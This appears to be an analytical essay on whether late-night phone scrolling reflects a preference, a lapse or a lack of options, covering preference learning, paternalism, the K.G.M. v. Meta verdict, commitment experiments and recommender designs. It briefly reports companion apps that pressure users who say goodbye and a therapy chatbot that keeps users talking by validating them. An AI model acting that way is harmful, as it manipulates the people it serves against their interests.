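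Their main example is a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even with complete information, unlimited attention and intelligence, and perfect self-control, this customer may still feel more like cake after seeing it first. This involves no error that better reasoning could correct, so we have no reason to expect the customer to have a single underlying preference that is independent of the counter's layout. The scroller may likewise understand both options perfectly and still want sleep at breakfast and the phone at eleven at night.

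Infante and colleagues suggest that, for some choices, a person may have no reward function to identify. This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that a person's reward function cannot be identified from their behaviour.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent who already holds the purified preferences. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how well someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A person whose preferences conflict has a reason to revise them, and the purified preferences are the ones they would hold after doing so.

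This seems right as a reply to the psychological objection, but coherence alone does not determine which preference the person should give up. The scroller can become coherent by going to bed at eleven or by abandoning the breakfast resolutions. An analyst can fairly call a false belief a mistake, since the person would usually agree once they knew the facts. But if the person already knows all the facts, an analyst who calls the late nights a mistake is taking a side in a conflict the person has not settled.

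### Choosing what is worse for oneself

Even a coherent, well-informed person may choose something that leaves them worse off. Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If another person's suffering makes you miserable, helping them out of sympathy also relieves you. If their suffering doesn't affect how you feel, but you think it is wrong and act to stop it, you act from commitment and may accept a loss to yourself.

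Someone might stay up until one every night answering messages from a friend in crisis, even though they would rather be asleep and are exhausted the next day, and they would do it again. A reward function learned from those nights puts a high value on using the phone. It describes what the person has resolved to do quite accurately, but it has the wrong sign as a measure of how well their life is going.

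An analyst who measures mood or tiredness and calls these nights a mistake is wrong, because the person was not trying to optimise either. It is also wrong to read the choices as evidence of welfare, as Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does by defining welfare in terms of choice. An assistant for this person needs a goal, either to protect their wellbeing or to serve their aims, and an account of error can't settle which it should be.

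### People who manage better, clinicians and platforms

An analyst could instead look to people who do better by some shared measure. Mill proposed a version of this in *Utilitarianism* (1861), arguing that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by almost everyone who has experienced both. Someone who used to scroll until one in the morning and now sleeps until seven has experienced both habits. If many such people say they would never go back, a person who still scrolls until one has a reason to take their judgement seriously.

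One objection to treating former scrollers as the experts is that people differ and somebody has to choose the measure. If the measure is hours of sleep, a nurse who works nights and reads on her phone until dawn counts as a poor performer. Former scrollers may also have enjoyed scrolling less to begin with. The suboptimality bounds in Kim and colleagues' method express the same comparison in numbers, and somebody has to specify those too. Former scrollers' experience is probably best used as advice that a current scroller can try for a week and reject.

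Clinicians have a stronger claim where illness is involved. They have seen how compulsions develop in many patients, and they usually look for distress or impairment, not just unusual behaviour, before making a diagnosis. Allcott and colleagues note that the main American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder but not social media addiction, whose definition researchers still dispute.

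Symptom checklists can make much ordinary behaviour look like illness. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, 84 per cent of participants often or always showed at least one sign of moderate addiction to their phones, and 41 per cent showed at least one sign of a more severe kind. Over 70 per cent usually checked their phone on waking. Yet few participants thought their phone made their life worse. Clinicians have also done serious harm when they followed prevailing opinion. For example, the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973.

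English law handles this fairly well by separating the ability to decide from the wisdom of the decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise choice does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity. The assessor asks whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. The bedtime scroller would almost certainly pass. A clinician could treat their insomnia, or notice that the late nights began with depression, but would have no authority to overrule their choice to use the phone.

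The platform knows more about the behaviour than anybody else. It can see when people hesitate, compare millions of users and test a change to the feed within days. But it also earns money from the time people spend, and it influences the choices it observes by deciding how to present the options.

Citing evidence from the recent American trials, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre that follows technology policy, reports that Meta correctly predicted that 99 per cent of teenagers would not opt in to a feature reminding them to take a break. A platform that knows hardly anyone will find or choose an optional setting cannot treat the low uptake as its users' considered view. Hardly any of Allcott and colleagues' participants used an app to restrict their phone use until a survey guided them through setting limits, and then most of them did, though the guidance may have pushed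 some of them too far.

### What the jury decided in K.G.M. v. Meta

Courts have recently had to judge some of this behaviour. K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, sued several platforms in Los Angeles, saying that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026 the jury found against Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube, with ten of the twelve jurors consistently in favour. It awarded her $3 million, holding Meta responsible for 70 per cent and YouTube for the rest. It also decided that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

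Jurors answered yes to all seven questions about Meta in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). They found that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and that this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also found that Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous for minors and that users would not realise it. They found that Meta had not warned users adequately, that a reasonable company would have, and that this failure was also a substantial factor in the harm.

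None of the questions was about what K.G.M. wanted. People can want things that harm them, as smokers and mountaineers do. A feature can also keep people online longer than they planned without harming them much, which is roughly what Allcott and colleagues found. Meta pointed to K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. But a "substantial factor" need not be the main cause, so the jury could accept both claims and still find the company liable.

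An earlier ruling by the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, is more relevant to what K.G.M. wanted. K.G.M. had testified that she used Instagram instead of Facebook because she liked what she saw there. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), Kuhl accepted that K.G.M.'s reason for starting might be relevant to the cause of her injury, but found evidence that the features affecting her continued use had also contributed. So K.G.M. may have liked the content and still stayed longer than she wanted. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user can likewise open an app for good reasons and have trouble leaving.

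The questions about warnings also concern choice, because a missing warning can cause harm only if someone would have acted on it. According to the ruling, K.G.M.'s mother gave undisputed testimony that she would never have given her daughter a phone had she known of the dangers. The informed decision that mattered may therefore have been the mother's. That is a sensible way to decide about a nine-year-old, but it is not evidence of what the nine-year-old wanted or what an informed adult would choose.

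### Can anyone separate the design from the content?

The case also depended on a legal distinction between posts and platform features, which fits badly with how people use a feed. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the jurors had to disregard the posts and consider only features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports Meta's argument that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform.

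Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* supports this with a thought experiment. It argues that if every post on Instagram were a video of paint drying, nobody would become addicted, even with the same endless scrolling and recommendations, so these features cannot be harmful in themselves. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* replies that an endless feed gives rewards at irregular intervals, like a slot machine, and that teenagers would be less likely to develop a problem without it.

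The paint-drying example shows that the features can't hold anyone without interesting content, but it doesn't show that they add nothing. A slot machine that never paid out would attract no gamblers, yet the lever and lights still matter on one that does. Kuhl took much the same view before the trial, when she noted that courts have refused to grant immunity merely because the harm would not have happened without other people's posts. But if content and design work together, a finding that the design contributed to someone's use leaves open how much they wanted the content.

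The companies' appeals will test the distinction. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that on 9 June Kuhl refused a new trial, finding substantial evidence of harm from Instagram's design "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". Meta gave notice of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), and YouTube followed within a week. All the companies in the next Los Angeles case settled before trial, the last being Snap on 2 November, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. In New Mexico, a jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for hiding the harm its apps did to young people's mental health, and a judge later added $567 million to pay for protective measures, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M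 To Address Harm To NM Kids*.

A jury hears one person's history in detail, while a legislature can consider everyone who uses a service, and voters can remove its members. But a law fits individual cases poorly, and a majority may simply disapprove of how a minority spends its time. California has avoided some of this difficulty by letting parents decide. Its law bars platforms from using algorithmic feeds to show content to children unless a parent consents, and in 2026 a federal judge again refused to block it, as Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports. For adults, a similar approach might require every app to offer time limits that users set themselves, one of the policies Allcott and colleagues discuss.

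### When may anyone interfere?

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good without their consent. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) collects several complaints that the verdict encourages paternalism. The columnist George Will objects to the case's "infantilizing premise" that people have too little agency to answer for what they do. The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky points out that all media try to keep people's attention, as novels and television series do with cliffhangers.

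Will's complaint is weak in K.G.M.'s case, since almost nobody thinks a six-year-old should be held responsible for her viewing habits, but it is stronger against an assistant that manages adults. Chemerinsky's comparison is harder to dismiss, because it is not obvious why staying up until three in the morning to finish a thriller is a good night while staying up until three to watch videos is a lapse. If the difference is that the reader is glad afterwards, then the person's own later judgment decides whether the behaviour was a mistake, and some people who stay up watching videos are also glad they did.

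Philosophers usually distinguish soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism stops people only when their choice is not really their own, for example because they don't know a crucial fact. Mill allowed that anyone may hold back a person who is about to step onto a bridge without realising it is unsafe. Hard paternalism overrides a choice that the person understands. Most of the apparent agreement about helping people to scroll less concerns soft paternalism, but this easily becomes hard paternalism when someone declares that nobody who understood the situation would choose as this person does.

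People whose lives are unusual have the most to lose from that move, because an algorithm that learns what is normal from the majority will tend to treat them as noisy versions of everyone else. Someone in chronic pain may scroll at three in the morning because nothing else distracts them, and an autistic person may watch the same video forty times because they love it. The problem is worse for people who are ill, because once an analyst has decided that someone's judgement is impaired, their objections can look like further symptoms. The analyst has then adopted a planner, in the sense used earlier, that explains away whatever the person says, so no protest could count as evidence that the analyst is wrong.

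But a ban on all interference would rule out what some ill people ask for. Some people with bipolar disorder write self-binding directives, which tell clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Tania Gergel and colleagues surveyed people with the condition in Britain and reported in 2021 that 82 per cent of the 565 who gave written answers endorsed the idea. Most of these supporters said that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. People who chose to answer may have had stronger views than those who didn't, but the result makes it hard to claim that respecting someone always means doing what they say at the time.

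In the bedtime version, a person sets their phone to lock at half past eleven and tells the assistant not to unlock it. When the assistant refuses at midnight, it follows one of the person's own decisions. But the person may have a good reason for changing their mind, such as a call from a friend in tears that they didn't know would come when they made the rule at breakfast. A delay of several minutes before the phone unlocks, as some of Allcott and colleagues' participants had, respects the rule without making it absolute.

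A commitment of this kind justifies only the interference it describes, and only for the person who made it. The popularity of time limits in that experiment is a good reason for a designer to offer them to everybody, but not a reason to impose them on people who don't want them.

### Targets other than preference

A designer could avoid part of the dispute by giving the assistant an aim other than satisfying preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that an AI system should meet standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on. A good librarian, for example, can find the book a reader asks for, mention a better one, and then stop making suggestions, all without a theory of what the reader really wants.

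Standards like these can settle some cases that preference inference finds difficult. The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested put emotional pressure on people who said goodbye. It is hard to establish whether those people secretly wanted to stay, but a companion that pretends to grab someone's arm has broken a reasonable rule of its role even if they did. Role standards are less useful for deciding whether an assistant should suggest sleep tonight, since a good answer presumably depends on what this particular person prefers. They also shift the argument about authority to who sets the standards, and platforms are likely to have more influence in that negotiation than people who scroll at night because they are in pain.

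Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object to another common assumption, that preferences exist before anybody measures them. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to general values. At eleven o'clock, the scroller may simultaneously want relief, aim to be rested for a meeting, think of themselves as a reliable colleague and value security. No single reward function for that moment would represent all four.

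Preferences also change as people act on them. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak. Wording can change preferences too. People favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by its death rate, although the two descriptions are equivalent. An assistant that asks every morning "Do you regret staying up?" may therefore produce some of the regret it records, while asking "Did you enjoy your evening?" may produce contentment.

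Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. They want those preferences to develop coherently, with good information and without manipulation, and in ways the person endorses on reflection. This describes what a feed or an AI companion does to its users more realistically than an account that treats their wants as fixed. But it also gives the system a much larger task, which is more dangerous if done badly. If an assistant has spent a year shaping what someone wants, it can't treat that person's approval as independent evidence that it did well.

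## What evidence would tell a preference from a lapse or a lack of options?

The bedtime record can't show whether scrolling is a preference, a lapse or the result of a lack of options, but the three explanations predict different behaviour when something about the choice changes.

| The change | If scrolling is a preference | If it is a lapse | If the person lacks options |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person chooses a day ahead | Chooses scrolling | Chooses sleep | Chooses scrolling over lying awake |
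| The person can set a limit on the app | Refuses | Accepts, if they foresee the lapse | Mostly refuses |
| A good alternative appears, such as a quiet bedroom | Scrolls about as much | Scrolls slightly less | Scrolls much less |
| Leaving the app no longer means missing out | Stays | Stays | Leaves, if missing out was the obstacle |
| The person learns that the phone keeps them awake | Carries on | Stops, if the false belief caused the lapse | Carries on until sleep is possible |
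| Somebody asks them after they have reflected | Would do it again | Would not do it again | Would do it again, but wishes the night had been different |

A good alternative might be an affordable therapist for someone who talks to a chatbot every night, or dinner with one friend for someone who stays home. All six tests can lead to the wrong conclusion.

### Choosing in advance

A choice made a day ahead may be too vague to count as a plan. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) cites research showing that people picture distant events abstractly, so a commitment made two days ahead can be little more than a good intention. It also describes a trial with 18,043 online learners, in which an invitation to schedule lectures in advance did not improve persistence. An analyst who treated every missed lecture as a lapse might be including learners who never firmly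 intended to attend.

People also change their plans because they learn something new. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) suggests offering people a choice between committing in advance and staying flexible. They should be willing to pay for commitment if they expect to be tempted, and for flexibility if they expect new information. At bedtime, the person could spend a dollar either to lock the phone at half past eleven or to keep the right to decide then. This test works only for people who anticipate the temptation.

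### Accepting and refusing limits

Accepting a limit looks like strong evidence of a lapse, since a limit only removes options. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* with 1,248 members of an American gym. Members could choose either $80 outright or $80 only if they visited at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, yet 64 per cent chose it when the threshold was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12 and 32 per cent when it was 16.

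Carrera and colleagues then made the opposite offer, $80 on condition of going *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted, and about half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Taking both is hard to explain as a defence against the same weakness. Some people probably misjudged the offers or felt that they ought to say yes. Acceptance was also unrelated to separate estimates of how much trouble each person had with self-control.

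Teaching members that they tended to overestimate their future visits made them more aware of the problem but less likely to take a contract to go more. That is reasonable, because someone who expects to fail expects to lose the $80. A phone limit carries no fine, so awareness might make people more likely to accept one. The mirror-image offer is still worth copying. Before treating acceptance of a cap on scrolling as a sign of lapses, an analyst could check whether the person would also accept a required minimum.

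Refusing a limit can also be misleading evidence of a preference. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4,500 people in Mexico City who had borrowed against valuables such as gold jewellery, which they would lose if they didn't repay. One group received the usual flexible loan, a second had to repay in three monthly instalments with a small fee for lateness, and a third could choose between the two. Only 11 per cent of the third group chose instalments.

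Compulsory instalments nevertheless cut borrowers' average costs by 19 per cent and defaults by 17.5 per cent. DiTraglia and colleagues isolated the effect on people who would have refused instalments by comparing the compulsory group with the group that had a choice, and found that the refusers' costs would fall too. Borrowers had put their chance of recovering their valuables at 92 per cent on average, but 44 per cent of loans ended in default. The researchers suspect that overconfident borrowers refused instalments because they thought they didn't need the protection, but their survey measure of overconfidence did not predict who refused.

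The same three-group design could test whether phone limits help the people who turn them down. The result would be harder to judge than with the loans, because almost every borrower wants their jewellery back cheaply, while people disagree about what makes a good evening.

### Changing the options or the facts

If someone puts down the phone when a new alternative appears, this shows that they prefer the alternative to scrolling, but not that they lacked good options before. A person who happily chose scrolling over sleep might still put the phone down for a visit from an old friend. The best alternative to add is therefore the one the person supposedly lacked, such as a quiet bedroom for the scroller with the noisy neighbour. If they keep scrolling, their wants may have adapted to the noise, or the habit may need a few weeks to fade.

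Removing the social penalty for leaving an app is difficult because it usually changes the app too. The students who would have paid for everyone to quit TikTok were imagining a campus without it. If half of someone's friends left, there would be fewer posts to enjoy, and even a contented user might quit. A cleaner test would keep the app unchanged and give people who quit another way to hear about plans, such as a group chat.

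To test for a false belief, an analyst has to change the belief, which takes more than stating the facts. In the gym study, telling members how often they had visited hardly changed their forecasts. The forecasts fell only after the researchers strengthened the message. If the scroller hears that the phone keeps them awake and keeps scrolling, the analyst should first find out whether they believed it.

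It is easy to ask people about a choice once they have had time to reflect, and their answers can separate regret about the choice from regret about the circumstances. Someone kept awake by music might say that they would scroll again on a night like that but would much rather have slept. However, the answers may express ideals rather than preferences, and they can change with the wording of the question.

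### Putting numbers on the readings

An analyst who considers the three readings equally likely at the start can combine the results of several tests with Bayes' rule. For each test, the analyst multiplies the current probability of each reading by the probability of the observed result under that reading, then rescales the products so that they add up to 100 per cent. The probabilities below are illustrative.

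| | Preference | Lapse | Lack of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Probability of accepting a limit | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Odds after the person accepts | 9% | 64% | 27% |
| Probability of scrolling less when a good alternative appears | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Odds after the person also scrolls less | 4% | 45% | 51% |

After the first test, a lapse is the most likely explanation, at 0.7 / (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.3), or 64 per cent. The second test nearly rules out a preference but leaves a lapse and a lack of options almost equally likely.

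The probabilities in the second and fourth rows are the analyst's assumptions about the planner. The figure of 0.7, for example, assumes that people who lapse usually know it and trust a limit to help. If they are as unaware of their lapses as the pawnshop borrowers seem to have been, a better figure might be 0.1. The same two observations then give probabilities of 7 per cent for a preference, 10 per cent for a lapse and 83 per cent for a lack of options. If accepting a limit is not evidence about self-control, as in the gym case, the first test no longer counts and the final probabilities are 15, 23 and 62 per cent.

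The calculation also assumes that the two results are independent under each reading. They wouldn't be for someone who accepts whatever an assistant proposes, and the overlap between the two kinds of gym contract suggests that such people are common.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to these tests, because accepting a limit is also behaviour. The tests replace one sweeping assumption about how people choose with several narrow ones. An analyst could base these on data from other people, for instance by recording how often known lapsers accept limits, but someone would first have to decide who counts as a lapser.

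### Inferring satisfaction from clicks

Some recommender systems try to learn what satisfies people without asking them. *MTRec* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats the user as the expert in inverse reinforcement learning and assumes that each response maximises the user's total "mental reward", meaning private satisfaction. Its algorithm infers a distribution of possible rewards for each response, and the recommender then trains on these rewards as well as on clicks.

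The method can detect some disappointments, because a reader who dislikes an article will probably avoid similar ones, which lowers the inferred reward of the original click. But someone who scrolls every night looks satisfied even if they regret it each morning, because the method assumes that people come back for what they like.

The evaluation has the same limitation. In a simulated version of the shopping site Taobao, Zhao and colleagues used 100,000 sessions with an average click rate above one half as expert data, so the experts were the users who clicked most. Training on the inferred rewards raised the click rate from 0.54 to 0.68 for one recommender and from 0.71 to 0.91 for another. In a seven-day trial on a video platform with tens of millions of daily users, viewing time rose by about 7 per cent.

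The researchers interpret the extra viewing as a sign of better recommendations, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a feed that was harder to stop watching would have the same effect. The researchers acknowledge that they have no true measure of satisfaction to compare with their estimates, and they plan large studies with people. Until then, the results show only that the method increases engagement, although it was meant to look beyond engagement to satisfaction.

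### Asking inside the feed

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, take the opposite approach and ask people while they scroll. Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid, and the extension prompts them when it can't determine whether a video matches one of these preferences. If someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest adding a preference to avoid them. It uses the answers to remove unwanted videos and insert wanted ones. It also searches for and likes suitable videos in a background tab to influence YouTube's algorithm.

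The researchers compared Compass with a version that had no prompts, so users had to start every change themselves. Eight people used Compass and seven used the other version, in up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

| Average per participant | Compass | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to a stated preference | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that matched what they wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
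| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

One person in the comparison group forgot that the software existed.

Some of the improvement in the feed was automatic, since Compass inserted videos itself. But the videos Compass users had asked for took up a larger share of their watch time than of their feed, so they probably weren't just asking for what they thought they should watch. Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive because they had few participants and recruited them through personal contacts. They found no significant difference in how much unwanted content people saw.

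Compass also gives little evidence about whether people wanted to be scrolling at all. Participants mostly wrote preferences about topics, such as Beatles history, and seldom about habits such as compulsive use, so a feed could match their stated preferences exactly and still keep them up until one in the morning.

A recommender can instead try to limit long sessions directly. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) combine two modules in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*. One module earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses a point when the user rejects it. The other earns a point when the user avoids content and loses a point for prolonged use. The team tested the combination on simulated users who mix habit with planning, running 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

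When the recommender optimised only for engagement, simulated users who found most of the content addictive tended to settle into compulsive use. Adding the second module reduced this, but many users eventually left. When every interaction updated both modules, more users settled into moderate use. Livella and colleagues had defined in advance which simulated behaviour counted as healthy and which as addicted. Their system therefore assumes that the behaviour defined as addicted is a lapse, without testing this, and would also discourage a person who had good reasons for a long session.

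### Choosing what to watch and what to ask about

An analyst with limited time can learn more by choosing which situations to observe. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm first observes the expert in each environment, then repeatedly picks the environment where another demonstration would most reduce its uncertainty. In simulations, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments.

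Given 100 random mazes, the algorithm often chose ones in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another. In the bedtime example, the equivalent would be to observe the person for a few nights on holiday, away from the music, or on a night when the phone is broken. Either would probably reveal more than observing another week at home.

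The method assumes that the expert plans optimally apart from noise of a known size. If the expert falls short of this, the method's guarantees weaken in proportion. Researchers can therefore use it to infer more quickly what a near-optimal person wants, but not to tell whether a choice was a lapse.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, address the missing step for one kind of error, inattention. Suppose a person teaching a robot to carry coffee always keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. To represent this, the researchers give each feature of the task its own rationality parameter:

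P(movement) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ),

where φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behaviour, so indifference (θᵢ = 0) and inattention (βᵢ = 0) look identical.

The robot therefore looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them. It tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations that take that feature into account. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after this explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The learned reward worsened by 0.018 when people gave demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when they gave them after watching the robot's own attempt.

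Merker and colleagues had told participants what to care about, and the explanation always named the right feature, so the study shows that a pointed question helps when people have overlooked something they already care about. An assistant could similarly say that it can't tell whether the person cares about being tired tomorrow, then see what they do over the next few evenings. If they keep scrolling, inattention becomes a less likely explanation, but temptation remains just as likely.

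### What it takes to steer a feed

Users can also supply evidence unprompted, by refusing what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this leaves them better off. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has a reflective and an impulsive self. Everyone spends longer on tempting posts, but some users benefit more from less tempting ones. The algorithm maximises time spent, so it serves tempting posts until it identifies such a user.

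Let a tempting post be worth r_a to this user and a wanted post r_b, which is larger. Opening every tempting post brings r_a each time. Refusing one brings nothing now, but if it reveals the user's type, every later post is worth r_b. With a discount factor γ per post, refusing is better when

γ r_b / (1 − γ) > r_a / (1 − γ),

or γ > r_a / r_b. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many posts ahead the user looks. It must exceed

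r_b / (r_b − r_a).

If a tempting post is worth 8 and a wanted one 10, the user has to look more than five posts ahead. If the tempting post is worth 9.5, they have to look more than twenty ahead, because there is less to gain from the sacrifice. Users who don't look far enough open everything, and their record is the same as that of people who love tempting posts. (These figures are for users who are too rare to influence what the algorithm shows by default. A larger group can steer it by refusing only occasionally.)

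A button that signals disinterest, at a small cost c in effort, makes this easier. The user can click it and still open some tempting posts, as long as they do so rarely enough that the algorithm would gain more time by serving wanted ones. If L is the average time spent on a wanted post divided by that on a tempting one, the required horizon falls to

(r_b − (r_a L − c)) / (r_b − r_a).

With r_a = 8, r_b = 10, L = 0.5 and c = 1, it falls from 5 posts to 3.5. If c, the effort of clicking, were 4, it would not fall at all. That effort also helps make the signal credible, since someone who enjoys tempting posts has no reason to do even a little work to get rid of them.

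Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot that can keep people talking by validating their feelings while delaying their progress. A user who sees the problem only after several sessions has to plan far ahead to resist, and a simple way to say "this isn't helping" would reduce how far ahead they need to plan. The model assumes, though, that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm correctly represents their strategy. On real platforms, people often can't tell whether feedback buttons do anything. Barua and colleagues cite this as a reason people rarely use them, so a missing click is weak evidence that a user is content.

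### Acting before the answer is clear

An assistant with odds of 4, 45 and 51 per cent still has to do something at eleven o'clock. Since a preference for scrolling now looks so unlikely, locking the phone may seem safe. But suppose, borrowing figures from earlier examples, that the lock costs 2.2 to a person who prefers scrolling, gains 0.8 for one who lapses, and costs 2.2 to one who would otherwise lie awake with nothing to do. The expected result is

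0.04 × (−2.2) + 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.51 × (−2.2) ≈ −0.85.

If earplugs work, offering them gains 2.8 for the person kept awake by music. It does almost no harm to the others, so the expected gain is about 1.4. The assistant can offer earplugs without knowing which reading is right, and the person's response is further evidence.

A phone lock that the person can cancel after ten minutes is also much safer than a permanent one. Somebody who can't sleep will cancel it and lose little, while somebody who picked up the phone without thinking may leave it on. A permanent lock would stop the assistant from seeing that difference. For the same reason, an assistant should still occasionally suggest company to a person who stays home, and any limit should expire unless the person renews it.

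Questions are most useful when the answer could change what the assistant does. The assistant should ask whether the scrolling is a lapse before it offers to lock the phone, but it can offer earplugs without asking. It should ask sparingly, because frequent questions are annoying and may influence the answers. If the person is losing sleep every night, leaving the phone alone also does harm, so a week's trial of a lock that they agree to and can cancel is probably better than months of observation.
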